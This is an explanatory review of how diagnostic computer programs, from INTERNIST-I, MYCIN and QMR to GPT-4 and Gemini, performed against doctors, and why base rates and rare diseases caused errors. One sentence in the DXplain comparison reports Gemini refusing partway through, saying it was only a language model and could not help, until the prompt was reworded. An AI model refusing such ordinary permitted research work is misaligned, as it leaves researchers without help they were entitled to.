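INTERNIST-I found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the clinicians 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the clinicians and the discussants each named 13. If misses and wrong diagnoses count equally, the program made 29 errors, practically the same as the clinicians' 28, and the discussants made 21.

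The discussants did better mainly because they made more definite diagnoses. They were right in 29 of 40 (73%), compared with 23 of 31 (74%) for the clinicians and 17 of 22 (77%) for INTERNIST-I. The program's definite diagnoses were about as reliable as the doctors', but it made far fewer of them. Its errors also tended to overlap with theirs. In 11 of its 18 misses, the clinicians, the discussant or both missed the diagnosis too, and in four of the five situations where it made a definite but wrong diagnosis, so did the discussant.

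These numbers are small, and a difference of three diagnoses between the program and the clinicians could easily be chance. The cases were also unusual. Journals publish CPCs because they are difficult and instructive, so the results are weak evidence of performance on ordinary patients, for whom both the program and the doctors might have done much better. INTERNIST-I, like MYCIN, started from facts that doctors had already gathered, which gave it an advantage over the hospital's clinicians. The discussants are a fairer comparison because they also worked from a prepared case, and they did clearly better than the program.

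Some of INTERNIST-I's errors came from gaps and mistakes in the profiles, and others from the program's design. Its most frequent error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. It also could not reason about anatomy. In one case it could not tell whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had an inflamed pancreas. The program also could not represent the order of events. Miller's history gives the example of appendicitis, in which pain typically begins around the navel, moves to the lower right within hours and is followed by fever. Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, can cause the same pains and fever in a different order over a much longer time. INTERNIST-I's entries for the two patients would have been identical except for one marking the pain as acute or chronic.

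Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. They thought it had done remarkably well for such simple methods, but said that cases from clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) should not be used to approve any program for use with patients. Approval would require a trial on new patients that compared the program with doctors on accuracy, cost and danger to the patient.

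### Four commercial programs

A full INTERNIST-I consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. Miller came to think that few doctors needed a machine to take over the whole case, since they still have some diagnostic ability when a patient puzzles them. He and his colleagues designed QMR as a set of tools for a doctor who remained in charge. Such a doctor can benefit from a list of possibilities even if the right one is not at the top. Later tests therefore usually checked whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on a program's list, an easier standard than the 1982 trial used.

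*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with three other programs on the market, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' theorem, while DXplain and QMR used weighted scores. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult real cases, and the researchers entered each summary in the vocabulary each program required. The experts also listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each case, so the researchers could compare a program's suggestions with that list as well as check whether it had found the final diagnosis.

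The correct diagnosis was on the programs' lists in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, the experts judged only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions relevant, or about four to seven in a list of 20. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists. In 63 of the cases, Meditel reproduced 39% of the experts' list, DXplain 38%, QMR 30% and Iliad 27% (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*).

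In the programs' favor, each suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. The experts were experienced specialists with time to think, so a busy doctor might have gained more. But these diagnoses were only worth considering and might not be the disease the patient had, and the study did not test whether doctors would tell the good suggestions from the bad. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs only for doctors who could use the relevant information and ignore the rest. An editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C.

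No program was best on every measure. In *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) calculated how seven scores were related across the 105 cases for each program. When a program listed the correct diagnosis, it also tended to reproduce more of the experts' list. Success also depended on whether the disease was in the knowledge base. Other relationships differed between programs, including whether longer lists were more or less relevant. They concluded that describing a program's performance fully requires several measures.

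The length of a program's list was unrelated to whether it contained the correct diagnosis. Adding diseases to a list can only improve its chance of including the right one, but the programs probably produced long lists when the findings were vague, and those were also the cases in which the right disease was hardest to find. The extra entries would then have only offset the difficulty.

### QMR with hospital patients

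The 1994 study used cases that experts had selected for their difficulty. Doctors at Foothills Hospital in Calgary tried QMR on cases chosen less selectively. They reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients admitted to a teaching unit between 1991 and 1993, and found 154 who had come in with an undiagnosed illness and later received a confirmed diagnosis. Two doctors who knew QMR but were not expert users entered the findings separately, without knowing the diagnosis. They used only the information available when the patient was referred, since that is when a doctor would want help.

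The correct diagnosis was among QMR's top five suggestions in 62 cases (40%) for one doctor and 56 (36%) for the other, a difference small enough to be chance. QMR had done about as well in the 1994 comparison, at 35%. Gaps in the knowledge base explained only a small part of the failures. The knowledge base contained the right diagnosis for 137 of the 154 patients, and for those patients the two doctors' success rates were still only 45% and 41%.

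A program's score depends heavily on how far down its list one looks. Riches and colleagues note that QMR put the correct diagnosis first in 23% of the Calgary cases and somewhere on the list in 65%, but some lists had more than 150 entries. One woman had fever, nausea, headache, lower abdominal pain and other symptoms that many diseases cause. QMR listed more than 200 possibilities for her, and the correct one, an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, was number 156. Her case would count as a success if the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere on the list, though a doctor could not realistically investigate 155 other diseases first.

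The amount of information also made a large difference. When users gave QMR all the final information from 27 published CPCs, including the results of investigations, it listed the right diagnosis among its top five for 93% of the cases. The Calgary cases were different, so the gap between the two results does not measure the effect of the extra information alone. But much of the gap probably reflects work doctors had already done in choosing the tests and interpreting the results.

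Such differences make an average across studies hard to interpret. Riches and colleagues combined 28 studies of general diagnostic programs and found that the programs listed the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases. Results from individual studies ranged from 25% to 98%, and the researchers attributed 97% of this variation to differences between the studies, such as the programs and cases used, rather than to chance. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias, often because of how they selected cases. Seven of the studies compared a program with doctors or students and together found no clear difference, but they were too few and too varied to show that the programs were equally good.

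### DXplain against two language models

QMR is no longer sold, but DXplain is still in use. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5. The study came from the Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory that develops DXplain.

The researchers used 36 difficult cases based on real patients at three academic medical centers. Definitive tests, follow-up or autopsy had confirmed the diagnoses. Other researchers had first used the cases in a 1999 trial with doctors, but as far as the team could find, nobody had published them. This matters because a language model's training data may include published cases and their answers, so the model could get those cases right without working out the diagnosis. The team had not used the cases to build DXplain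 either, although DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses.

The language models received the text of each case as written. DXplain needed much more human help because it accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Three doctors from outside the DXplain team read each case and marked the findings. Two members of the team, who did not know the diagnoses, then translated every finding that at least two of the doctors had marked into DXplain's terms. The doctors agreed almost completely about what the findings were, but not about which mattered for the diagnosis. In a sample of the cases, all three doctors marked only 20% of the findings that at least one of them considered relevant.

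The researchers ran DXplain once with all the findings and once with only the relevant ones. They asked each language model to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini replied that it was only a language model and could not help, so they reworded its prompt. They then looked for the correct diagnosis in the first 25 entries from each system, which removed the differences in length that had complicated earlier comparisons. These are the results, using DXplain's run with all the findings:

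| Correct diagnosis, out of 36 cases | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top 5, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| In the top 25, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the top 5, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

DXplain listed more of the correct diagnoses than GPT-4 or Gemini, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory results, it led GPT-4 by three cases and Gemini by five. If the systems were equally good, gaps at least that large would arise by chance about 36% of the time for GPT-4 and 19% for Gemini. A study of 36 cases is too small to show that the systems were equal, or to show which was better unless the difference is very large.

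The ranking of the systems is even less certain because GPT-4 did much better in another test on the same 36 cases. Feldman and colleagues mention that another researcher, Rutledge, found the correct diagnosis among GPT-4's top six suggestions 61% of the time. They consider this consistent with their own 64%, but that figure is for the top 25. In their study, GPT-4 had the correct diagnosis in its top five in only 36% of cases, and one extra place on the list is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The prompt, the version of the model, or how strictly the researchers judged a match may have differed, and a language model can also give different answers to the same question. Any of these could easily make a bigger difference than DXplain's lead of one case in the top five.

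DXplain did no better when it was given only the findings that doctors thought important. With laboratory results included, it listed 26 correct diagnoses from all the findings and 23 from the doctors' selection. Some of its nine misses were easy to explain. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the knowledge base counted such a long illness too heavily against that diagnosis. In another case, the patient had a bleed around the brain, but the case description said that a scan had shown none.

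The systems often missed different cases. Across all versions of the cases, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis at least once for 27 of the 36 patients, and one or both language models listed it for six of the other nine, for a total of 33. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two kinds of system, perhaps with a language model extracting the findings for DXplain. The total of 33 does not show how much this would help doctors, though, because they would have to read three lists of 25 diagnoses, and the study did not test whether anyone could pick out the right one.

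The researchers ran both language models in March 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*, 2025), a month before the comparison with DXplain appeared. Its replacement, GPT-4o, left ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The AMIE study in Boston already used a newer Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentages for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 therefore describe language models as of early 2024, when they had roughly caught up with a program that specialists had been refining for about 40 years.

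## Why did base rates cause errors?

A program may store an accurate profile of every disease and still rank the diseases badly if it gives the wrong weight to how common each one is. MYCIN did not represent base rates separately in its reasoning. The Leeds program did much worse with doctors' estimates than with counted frequencies, and INTERNIST-I mixed base rates into numbers it added together. A correct base rate could also become wrong when a program moved to a hospital with different patients.

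### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN's builders first planned to use probabilities and Bayes' theorem, as most diagnostic programs then did. But *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) reports that researchers rarely had enough data to estimate the probabilities the theorem requires, and that most physicians were not used to thinking in ratios of probabilities. Physicians were more willing to judge whether evidence counted for or against a disease and then rate its strength.

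The builders therefore gave each rule a certainty factor (CF), a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should change belief in a hypothesis. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. If the evidence makes the hypothesis more probable, the definition is

CF = [P(H | E) − P(H)] ÷ [1 − P(H)]

and if the evidence makes it less probable,

CF = [P(H | E) − P(H)] ÷ P(H)

A positive certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises a probability from 20% to 60% removes 40 of the 80 points of doubt, so its certainty factor is 0.5.

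The base rate, P(H), appears in this definition, but nobody entered it into MYCIN. Experts supplied the certainty factors directly, and the program combined them without converting them back into probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the builders' account, defends this by arguing that each organism has a low probability when many are possible and nothing is yet known about the patient. If P(H) is close to zero, the certainty factor is almost equal to P(H | E), so ranking organisms by certainty factor gives nearly the same order as ranking them by probability. The builders thought this reasonable for identifying an organism, which was MYCIN's main diagnostic task. They admitted that it fails for yes-or-no questions, because one of the two answers starts with a probability of at least 50%.

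Adams showed what can go wrong when the starting probabilities are not small. Suppose the same evidence raises the probability of hypothesis A from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of hypothesis B from 0.2 to 0.8:

CF for A = (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

CF for B = (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.75

B has the higher certainty factor, but A is still more probable. Both certainty factors correctly measure the change in each hypothesis's probability. MYCIN was wrong to rank hypotheses by them, because a doctor choosing between A and B needs to know which is more likely now. Adams notes that the problem would not arise if all the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand.

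In the mid-1980s, Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* found another fault in the definition. The result depends on the order in which the evidence is applied. Suppose the starting probability is 0.4 and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. Applying the favorable evidence first raises the probability to 0.82, and the unfavorable evidence then lowers it to 0.41. In the reverse order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

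Heckerman kept the properties that the builders had wanted, such as getting the same result in any order, and looked for a measure of change that had them. Any such measure turned out to be a function of the likelihood ratio. In the version that Heckerman gives in a later article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a likelihood ratio λ of 1 or more corresponds to

CF = 1 − 1/λ

Under this reading, two rules with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 have likelihood ratios of 2 and 10. Multiplying these gives 20, and 1 − 1/20 is 0.95. MYCIN's own formula for combining two positive factors gives the same answer:

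0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

The builders had therefore reproduced part of Bayes' theorem while looking for an alternative to it, but they left out the odds before the evidence. A certainty factor of 0.9 multiplies the odds of an infection by 10. If one patient in ten has the infection, its probability rises to about 53%, but if one in 100 has it, the probability rises only to about 9%.

MYCIN still did well in the meningitis trial, probably partly because its rules included some base rates. One rule linked the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, with certainty factors from published studies of how often each cause occurs. It probably also helped that the program didn't have to pick a single organism. When Clancey and Cooper rounded every certainty factor to the nearest half, the list of organisms changed in nine of the ten trial cases, but the treatment changed in only three. The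 builders conceded that if MYCIN had needed a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt its choice.

In 1976, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, argued in an internal memo for considering a version with base rates. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already performing well. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more. That number could combine different things. For example, the rule for treating *Pseudomonas* in burned patients had extra weight because the bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's certainty factor therefore reflected both how likely the infection was and how dangerous it would be to miss. Ledley and Lusted had considered these in separate steps.

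### Doctors' estimates and counted frequencies

The Leeds program used Bayes' theorem with explicit probabilities, but its accuracy depended on where those probabilities came from. The team ran the program on 472 patients, once with frequencies from patient records and once with clinicians' estimates. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979) reports an accuracy of 91.1% with the records and 82.2% with the estimates. Using estimates therefore doubled the number of misdiagnosed patients, from about 42 to about 84.

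Other researchers got mixed results. Rogers and colleagues cite a study by Birk's team in which accuracy fell from 84% to below 70% when doctors' estimates replaced recorded frequencies. Gustafson's team found that estimates worked as well as recorded frequencies and took less time and money to collect. Doctors' estimates may be good enough for some diseases, or when researchers ask for them in a suitable way. But the accuracy of Bayesian programs ranged from 57% to 100% across the studies Rogers and colleagues reviewed, so using Bayes' theorem did not by itself guarantee good results.

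These comparisons do not show how much of the error came from base rates, because doctors may also have misjudged how often each finding occurs in each disease, which Bayes' theorem also requires. *Estimating disease likelihood*, a commentary in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, provides more direct evidence on how well doctors judge the probability of a disease. It discusses a study that gave clinicians three patient scenarios. Only slightly more than half of the clinicians came within 20 percentage points of the correct probability for angina and stroke. For deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, fewer than one in ten did. Most guessed too high. According to the commentary, the "correct" value was itself an average from a range of observed frequencies, so some of the apparent errors may not have mattered for treatment.

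Even 20 percentage points is a generous margin when a disease is rare. A doctor who estimates 22% when the true figure is 2% is within that margin but overstates the odds about 14 times. Entering that estimate in a program as a base rate would have the same effect as adding a strongly positive test result that the patient never had.

### Hidden base rates in INTERNIST-I

INTERNIST-I had no list of base rates, but its evoking strengths partly depended on them. A strength of 1 meant the disease was a rare or unusual cause of the finding, and a strength of 3 meant it was the most common cause but not the overwhelming one. For example, suppose half of the patients with each of two liver diseases have jaundice, and one disease is ten times as common as the other. The more common disease then causes ten times as many cases of jaundice, so it gets a higher evoking strength, even though jaundice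 is equally frequent in both.

Including a disease's base rate in the points for one finding is reasonable, but INTERNIST-I added the points from many findings. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, a mid-1980s paper, Horvitz and Heckerman objected that the program's builders obtained evoking strengths from experts much as they would have obtained the probability of a disease after a finding. The program then summed these strengths as if each measured only a change in belief. The sum therefore counted a disease's base rate again with every finding, when it should have counted it only once.

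In INTERNIST-I, this error could grow with each finding. Suppose two competing diseases explain the same findings, and each finding is equally frequent in both. However many of these findings a patient has, the odds between the two diseases should stay at the ratio of their base rates. But if every finding has an evoking strength of 3 for the common disease and 1 for the rare one, the common disease gets 20 points for each finding and the rare one gets 4. After six findings, the common disease leads by 96 points, which is more than the 90-point lead INTERNIST-I needed to conclude that the patient had it.

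The builders of another diagnostic program had planned to use INTERNIST-I's method, so they asked their expert for an evoking strength and a frequency for every disease and finding. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* reports that they and the expert later realized the evoking strengths were closely related to the probability of the disease given the finding. They discarded the expert's evoking strengths and calculated new ones from base rates and finding frequencies.

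Heckerman's later article gives a practical reason for asking experts about frequencies. Doctors prefer to estimate how likely a symptom is in a given disease rather than how likely the disease is in someone with the symptom.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A program can also err by counting related findings separately, as INTERNIST-I did with the two bilirubin results. Suppose two findings each have a likelihood ratio of 10 and the disease has a base rate of 1%. If the findings are independent both in patients with the disease and in those without it, together they raise its probability to about 50%. If the second always accompanies the first, it adds no information, and the correct probability is about 9%. A program that multiplies by both ratios gives about 50% in either case.

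MYCIN's method had the same weakness. Heckerman compares it to hearing on the radio, on television and in a newspaper that thousands of people have died in a disaster, and then learning that all three reports came from one telephone interview. The certainty-factor formula would treat them as three independent reports. It also turned many weak pieces of evidence into near certainty very quickly. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.3 each combine to

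1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If several of those rules depend on the same underlying fact, 0.97 is far too high. MYCIN's builders knew that their formula approached 1 quickly and considered ways to slow it down, but they reported that this never became a serious problem for infectious diseases.

### QMR with explicit probabilities

In *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (1990), Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tried to correct how QMR handled base rates by rebuilding it with explicit probabilities. They took the base rates from statistics on 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. The disease names in the statistics closely matched those in the knowledge base only about 60% of the time, so they matched the rest approximately and adjusted obvious outliers by judgement.

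They used the frequency ratings in QMR's profiles for the links between diseases and findings. Miller converted the five ratings into probabilities of 2.5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 98.5%. The new version did not need evoking strengths, since base rates and frequencies are enough to calculate how strongly a finding supports a disease.

Because a patient can have several diseases, the researchers also needed a rule for findings with more than one possible cause. They assumed that each disease produces a finding independently. If one disease causes fever in 50% of patients and another causes it in 80%, the probability of fever in a patient with both is

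1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9

The knowledge base contained 534 diseases, so an exact calculation would have had to consider all 2⁵³⁴ combinations of them. The researchers estimated the answer by random sampling instead.

They compared the two versions on 23 teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, each with one disease as the correct diagnosis. Here is how many times each version ranked it highly:

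| Position of the correct diagnosis | QMR | QMR with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 |
| In the top 10 | 21 | 20 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 |

The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also ran QMR only once per case, without the follow-up questions its developers intended, so the comparison may have understated how much it could help a doctor.

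One of the worst results for the version with probabilities was for a patient with papillary thyroid cancer, which it ranked 57th and QMR ranked second. The program heavily penalized the cancer because its profile did not include the patient's high level of the thyroid hormone T3. The case's author had intended the patient's use of oral contraceptives to explain the high T3. The program could not connect the two because it assumed that findings were independent once the patient's diseases were fixed. Shwe and colleagues thought that adding links between findings would help.

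Correct base rates therefore did not make up for the model's other simplifications. But these cases were a poor test of whether base rates help, because an expert wrote each one to illustrate a disease, and teaching cases do not contain diseases in the same proportions as a hospital's patients. A program that correctly favors common diseases could score worse on such cases and still do better on a ward. A hospital can also replace an explicit base rate with its own figure, an advantage this test did not measure. Shwe and colleagues suggested starting with experts' estimates for diseases with little data and updating them as local cases accumulated.

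### Moving a program to another hospital

The 1972 Leeds trial shows why local figures matter. The program diagnosed appendicitis in 84 of the 85 patients who had it and in 6 of the 149 who had non-specific pain. Among these two groups, 84 of its 90 diagnoses of appendicitis were right, or about 93%.

Now suppose a clinic used the program on 1,000 patients with either appendicitis or non-specific pain, and only 2% had appendicitis. If the program's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would find nearly all of the 20 appendicitis cases, but it would also diagnose appendicitis in about 39 of the other 980 patients. Only about one third of its appendicitis diagnoses would be right.

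This calculation assumes that the program's rates of missed cases and false alarms stay fixed, but both might change. Patients might come to such a clinic earlier, before appendicitis has produced its typical signs, and the program would miss more cases. Those with non-specific pain might be less tender than patients sent to hospital, which would reduce false alarms. Entering the clinic's own base rate would also change both rates, because the program would require stronger evidence before ranking appendicitis first.

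Hasman reports that the Leeds program ran into problems when other hospitals adopted it. Their referral policies differed, which could change the base rates. Doctors' choices of which patients to enter also mattered, because the program covered only a few conditions. Doctors elsewhere interpreted some terms differently, too. If "tenderness" covers milder cases at another hospital than at Leeds, the stored frequencies will be wrong there as well, and updating the base rates will not correct them. Hasman warns that using the program in such circumstances could be dangerous, and says that the Leeds team had to do much more work, such as training doctors, before other hospitals could make the best use of it. Differences in base rates or in the use of terms could have contributed to the program's poor results in Sutton's Scottish test.

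### The Epic sepsis model

The same questions arose decades later with a program that hundreds of American hospitals used. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, supplied a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital system, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. The results covered 38,455 hospital stays:

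| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Most of the sepsis patients it caught were already receiving treatment, and only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

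Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays, and this low base rate helps explain why so many alerts were false. The bigger problem was that, with a false-positive rate of 17%, alerts were only about twice as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it. Even if half of all patients had had sepsis, about a third of the alerts would still have been false.

Wong and colleagues also measured how well the score separated patients with sepsis from those without it, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC in Michigan was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A change in the base rate alone cannot cause such a drop, because the AUC compares one patient from each group, however large the groups are. The patients, the way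 staff recorded data, or the definition of sepsis must have differed in a way that affected the scores. Adjusting the model for Michigan's base rate would have left its AUC at 0.63.

### Risk estimates from language models

A language model has no table of base rates to inspect or replace, so researchers have to infer from its behavior how it judges risk. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* for four models whose internal calculations they could examine: Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion.

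The researchers gave each model descriptions of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset. Each description contained eight facts, including the woman's age, glucose level and body mass index. The model had to classify her risk of developing diabetes within five years as HIGH or LOW. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to HIGH compared with LOW as its next word, rather than asking it for a percentage. This measure is not necessarily the same as the model's estimate of the woman's chance of diabetes.

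The models' internal activity contained useful information about risk. A simple classifier using only this activity separated women who developed diabetes from those who did not with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as conventional statistical methods using the original data. The dataset is old and widely used, so the models may have seen it in training, and the result could be worse for new patients.

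When the prompt did not mention the consequences of errors, the smaller Llama model labelled 88% of the women who developed diabetes as HIGH, but also 51% of those who did not. About 35% of the women in the dataset developed diabetes, so the model labelled nearly two thirds of all the women HIGH, and slightly more than half of those labels were wrong. With the same two rates in a population where 10% develop diabetes, about 84% of the HIGH labels would be wrong.

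Giving too many HIGH labels does not prove that a model overestimates risk, because it may be treating a missed case as worse than a false alarm. Liu and colleagues therefore told the models how costly each error was. If missing a case is X times as costly as a false alarm, the best policy is to label a woman HIGH whenever her probability of diabetes is above

1 ÷ (1 + X)

The threshold for a HIGH label is about 5% when a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 95% when a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed case. Treating missed cases as worse should therefore produce more HIGH labels, and treating false alarms as worse should produce fewer.

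The researchers tried three ways of wording the costs with each of the four models. The model responded in the right direction to both kinds of cost, and consistently as the cost increased, in only two of the 12 combinations. A larger number usually shifted the answers in the same direction, whichever error it referred to. The models had information about both the risk and the costs but did not reliably combine them into a decision.

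These models date from 2024 and are far less capable than the best current ones, so the failures may not apply to newer systems. The study also does not show whether the models use base rates correctly, since all the women came from one dataset with one base rate. A good AUC does not show this either. If a model made every woman's odds of diabetes ten times too high, the women would stay in the same order, so the AUC would not change. Finding that error requires checking calibration.

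## Why were rare diagnoses hard?

A program cannot diagnose a disease that is missing from its list. A rare disease that is on the list will rank low because of its low base rate, unless the findings point to it very strongly. A program that favors rare diseases to make up for this will suggest many that the patient does not have. Published tests often hid these difficulties, because researchers left out cases that a program could not solve or used collections of cases in which rare diseases were common.

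### Diseases missing from the list

The eight patients in the 1971 Leeds trial whose conditions were not among the program's seven cost it less than three percentage points of accuracy. Missing diseases mattered far more for INTERNIST-I. Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 published cases for its 1982 trial and dropped 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses. They considered such cases unfair, since the program could not have reached those diagnoses. They also thought the number unsurprising. By their estimate, the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient has three major diagnoses and the knowledge base has a 75% chance of containing each one, the chance that it contains all three is

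0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

This is close to the 45% of cases (19 of 42) that they kept. So a program can cover three quarters of all diseases and still be unable to solve most complicated cases completely.

Leaving out cases whose diagnoses were not in INTERNIST-I's knowledge base raised the program's score. It found 58% of the diagnoses in the 19 cases. If the test had also included the quarter of diagnoses the program lacked, it would have found about 0.75 × 58%, or 44%. The hospital clinicians' 65% would probably have changed little, because doctors could name any disease and Miller and colleagues report that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the others. The program would then have trailed the clinicians by about 20 points instead of seven.

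The exclusions probably also left patients with simpler cases. At 75% coverage, a patient with one major diagnosis has a 75% chance of staying in the trial, but a patient with four has a 32% chance. The 19 remaining patients had 2.3 major diagnoses on average, fewer than the three in the team's calculation. Dropping cases is reasonable in a test of how well a program reasons about the diseases in its knowledge base, but a doctor deciding whether to use the program also needs to know how many diseases are missing.

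A complete list is hard to build because there are more than 7,000 rare diseases. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines these as diseases that affect fewer than one person in 2,000. Researchers discover another 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases each year. Keeping up with the new ones alone would take 10 to 20 people working full time at the pace of INTERNIST-I's contributors.

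Language models can have gaps in the diseases they cover, even though they have no list of diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Haichao Chen, Songchi Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called RaDaR on 49,170 published cases, which covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding 104,666 artificial cases, which language models wrote from lists of each disease's features, raised the share to 33%. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases were still missing from the cases, although the model's earlier general training may have included some of them.

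Letting a model look things up can fill many of these gaps. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026), using 150 cases whose diseases they could not link to Orphanet, a standard catalogue of rare diseases. Most such diseases are probably new or poorly indexed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 6% of these cases without help and in 31% when it could search public medical databases. The full system, liteOdyssey, did so in 61%. It gives the model a written procedure for deciding what to look up and how to weigh it, which clinicians helped revise.

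### Ranking rare diseases against common ones

Suppose a patient's symptoms could come from a disease that affects one person in 100,000 or from one that affects one in 100. Based on prevalence alone, the odds against the rare disease are 1,000 to 1. If 90% of patients with the rare disease are tired, compared with 30% of those with the common one, then finding that the patient is tired triples the odds of the rare disease, but the odds against it are still more than 300 to 1.

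If a common disease is 1,000 times as prevalent as a rare one, the rare disease is the likelier diagnosis only when the findings are more than 1,000 times as frequent in patients who have it. A single finding that occurs in 90% of patients with the rare disease would have to occur in fewer than one in 1,100 patients with the common one. A biopsy or genetic test may be that specific, but few symptoms are. Several weaker findings can together have the same effect. Three independent findings, each ten times as frequent in the rare disease, make the two diseases equally likely, and a fourth makes the rare disease ten times as likely as the common one.

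Rare diseases are also numerous enough to be common as a group. *RareLens* (Xi Chen, Hongru Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that they affect an estimated 3.5% to 5.9% of the population. A correct ranking of diagnoses can hide a patient's overall chance of having one. If a patient has a 20% chance of having some rare disease, spread evenly over 50 candidates, each candidate has a probability of only 0.4%. Five common diseases with probabilities of at least 1% each would fill a list of five, and the doctor would see no sign that a referral to a geneticist might be worthwhile.

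Reserving all five places for rare diseases would be no better, because the list would contain the right disease for only 2% of such patients (5 × 0.4%) and would leave out every common explanation. This may be one reason experts judged most of the programs' suggestions irrelevant in the 1994 comparison.

A program could instead report the total probability of a rare disease separately from its ranking. It could also follow Ledley and Lusted's third step and list an unlikely disease if it is dangerous, treatable, and detectable with a cheap test.

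### Puzzle cases as test material

Journals tend to publish cases that are unusual, which changes the base rates. Suppose that, for a certain set of findings, 1,000 patients have a common disease for every one with a rare disease. If journals publish one in ten of the rare cases and one in 100,000 of the common ones, there will be ten published cases of the rare disease for each one of the common disease. Two programs that always give the same answer would then score as follows:

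| Answer the program always gives | Right in published cases | Right in ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| The rare disease | 91% | 0.1% |
| The common disease | 9% | 99.9% |

The publication rates are invented, but they show how a score on puzzle cases can rank the worse program for ordinary practice above the better one. Even if both programs have exact figures for how often each finding occurs in each disease, the one that doesn't account for how common the diseases are outside the journal gets the higher score.

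Puzzle cases are still useful because they usually have firm answers and enough detail for a computer to analyse, and they expose faults that easier cases might not. In one case from the 1982 trial, INTERNIST-I diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy and then attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium can contribute to encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Its disease profiles did not distinguish factors that lead to a disease from the disease's effects.

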